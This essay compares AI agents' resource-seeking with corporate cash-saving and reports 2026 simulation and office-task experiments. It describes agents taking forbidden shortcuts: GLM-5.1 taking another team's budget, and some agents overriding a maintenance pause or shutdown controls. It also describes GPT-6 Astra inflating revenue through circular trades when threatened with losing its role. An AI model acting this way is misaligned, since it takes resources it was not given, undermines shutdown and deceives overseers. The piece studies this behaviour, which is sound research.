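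The November 2026 version shows how expensive this is. Each company now starts with $7,000 and earns 5% a year on its cash. A roaster that does nothing for 90 days loses $2,806, because it pays $2,700 in running costs and about $176 worth of coffee spoils, while its cash earns only about $70 in interest. From the same starting position, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made an average profit of $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra made $14,369.

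A roaster in this market goes bankrupt if its balance turns negative, so it needs some protection against running short. Claude Opus 5.5 managed with very little cash. On day 14 of one run, it calculated that its balance would drop to about $550 on day 19, before its customers paid. It decided to pay its suppliers only on the due date from then on, which in effect gave it a free credit line.

Much of Claude Sonnet 5.5's profit came from bargaining hard within the rules, partly at its suppliers' expense. The two farmers together earned $3,100 when Sonnet ran the roaster, compared with $5,000 to $13,000 when other models ran it. All six companies together earned $44,000 in Sonnet's runs, $10,000 less than when GPT-6 Astra ran the roaster.

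### Taking what nobody gave them

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) tested ten models for unauthorised behaviour on office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget without approval. The models used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

The rate depended heavily on the conditions. Working back from the published differences gives these counts, each out of 210 runs:

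| Condition | Runs that used the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

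Blocking the official route raised the rate of shortcut use from 2% to 18%, while telling the agent that the task was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was permitted but useless, only one run used it. An agent that valued extra resources or access for their own sake would have had a reason to take them anyway, so this suggests that the agents mostly used the shortcut to finish the task.

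Only 54 of the 86 runs broke a clear rule. In the other 32, the rules were vague or allowed the shortcut. Many of the shortcuts had little to do with acquiring resources. For example, some agents overrode a maintenance pause or interfered with the controls for shutting down a machine.

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the shortcut in about 17% of their runs and accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used it. These rates are from the spring of 2026 and may not hold for the newer versions that have since replaced these models.

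In one task where the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 cut its cloud spending as far as it safely could and was still 500 credits short. It took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished.

### Is a blocked route like a financing constraint?

A firm that has trouble raising outside money saves more of its income, and an agent that can't get what it needs through the official route is more likely to take it some other way. In both cases, the behaviour depends on how easily the firm or agent can get the resource by normal means, as well as on how useful the resource is.

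But a firm that saves keeps its own money, whereas GLM-5.1 took another team's budget. That is more like a manager taking money from a restricted fund to finish a favourite project. Research on precautionary saving barely covers this kind of agency cost.

Another difference is that firms save before a shortage, while the agents usually acted after it had begun. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could confirm from the records that an agent had used a shortcut to complete its task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of these it had tried the official route first. In 69 it had also opened the relevant rules before breaking or bypassing them.

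GLM-5.1 took exactly the 500 credits it lacked and kept no reserve. The tests therefore can't show whether an agent would keep acquiring resources after meeting an immediate need, or when it would stop. For firms, the stopping point is the payout boundary, the level of cash above which they pay the excess to shareholders.

The experiment also closed the official route completely, so an agent had to take the shortcut or fail. For firms, outside money usually gets more expensive gradually, and a firm that is short of money can shrink a project instead of abandoning it. We can't tell from this experiment how agents would behave if the official route took 10% or 50% more resources.

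Even so, a blocked agent doesn't always need more resources. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents whose official route was blocked used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. Reporting gave them an acceptable way to stop without supplying any money. Reminding them of the rules worked equally well. These samples are small and come from the two models with the highest rates, so other models may respond differently.

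### Skill, willingness and assigned goals

In every one of the business simulations, someone told the agent to make money or build up assets, so a large balance is a sign that it did its job well and not evidence for instrumental convergence. The office tasks came closer to testing the thesis, because nobody had asked the agents to acquire anything for its own sake. The table shows how we should read some of the results:

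| | Told to make money or build up assets | Given some other task |
|---|---|---|
| **Acquired resources** | Planning skill: GPT-6.1 Sol's vending business | Willingness to break a rule: GLM-5.1's budget transfer |
| **Did not** | Poor planning: GPT-5.4 as finance chief | Restraint, or failure to find the shortcut: GPT-5.5's reported shortage |

Agents may also use bad methods to reach an assigned goal, such as circular trades, in which companies sell the same goods back and forth to inflate their sales. In June 2026, Sugiura and colleagues tested for this by giving the roaster a revenue target of $50,000 and telling it that it would lose its role if it missed. They found no circular trades, and suggested that the models might not yet be able to plan that far ahead.

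In November the researchers tested the idea again over 30 days, with GPT-6 Astra running both roasters, and found circular trades at inflated prices in all three runs. Revenue averaged about $34,500, but profit was only $187. The trades made the company look much more successful without giving it more to spend. When the researchers added a sentence saying that an auditor would review the transactions, or that such trades were fraud, the inflated trades disappeared and revenue fell by half.

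The contrast suggests that models can find new ways to misbehave as they become more skilled, so a weak planner's good record may not last. But the June and November experiments also differed in their design, and one used two copies of the same model, which may have made cooperation easy. Greater skill also doesn't always lead to rule-breaking. GPT-5.5 was the most profitable model in the first coffee market but never used a shortcut in the office tasks.

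None of these experiments tests the thesis the way the research on corporate cash does. A closer match would give an agent a task unrelated to money, such as translating a set of documents, and more income than it needs. The agent could spend the surplus, keep it for later or return it. Researchers could vary how hard it is to get more money later and how much it costs to keep a balance, then record whether the agent builds a reserve and when it starts giving money back.
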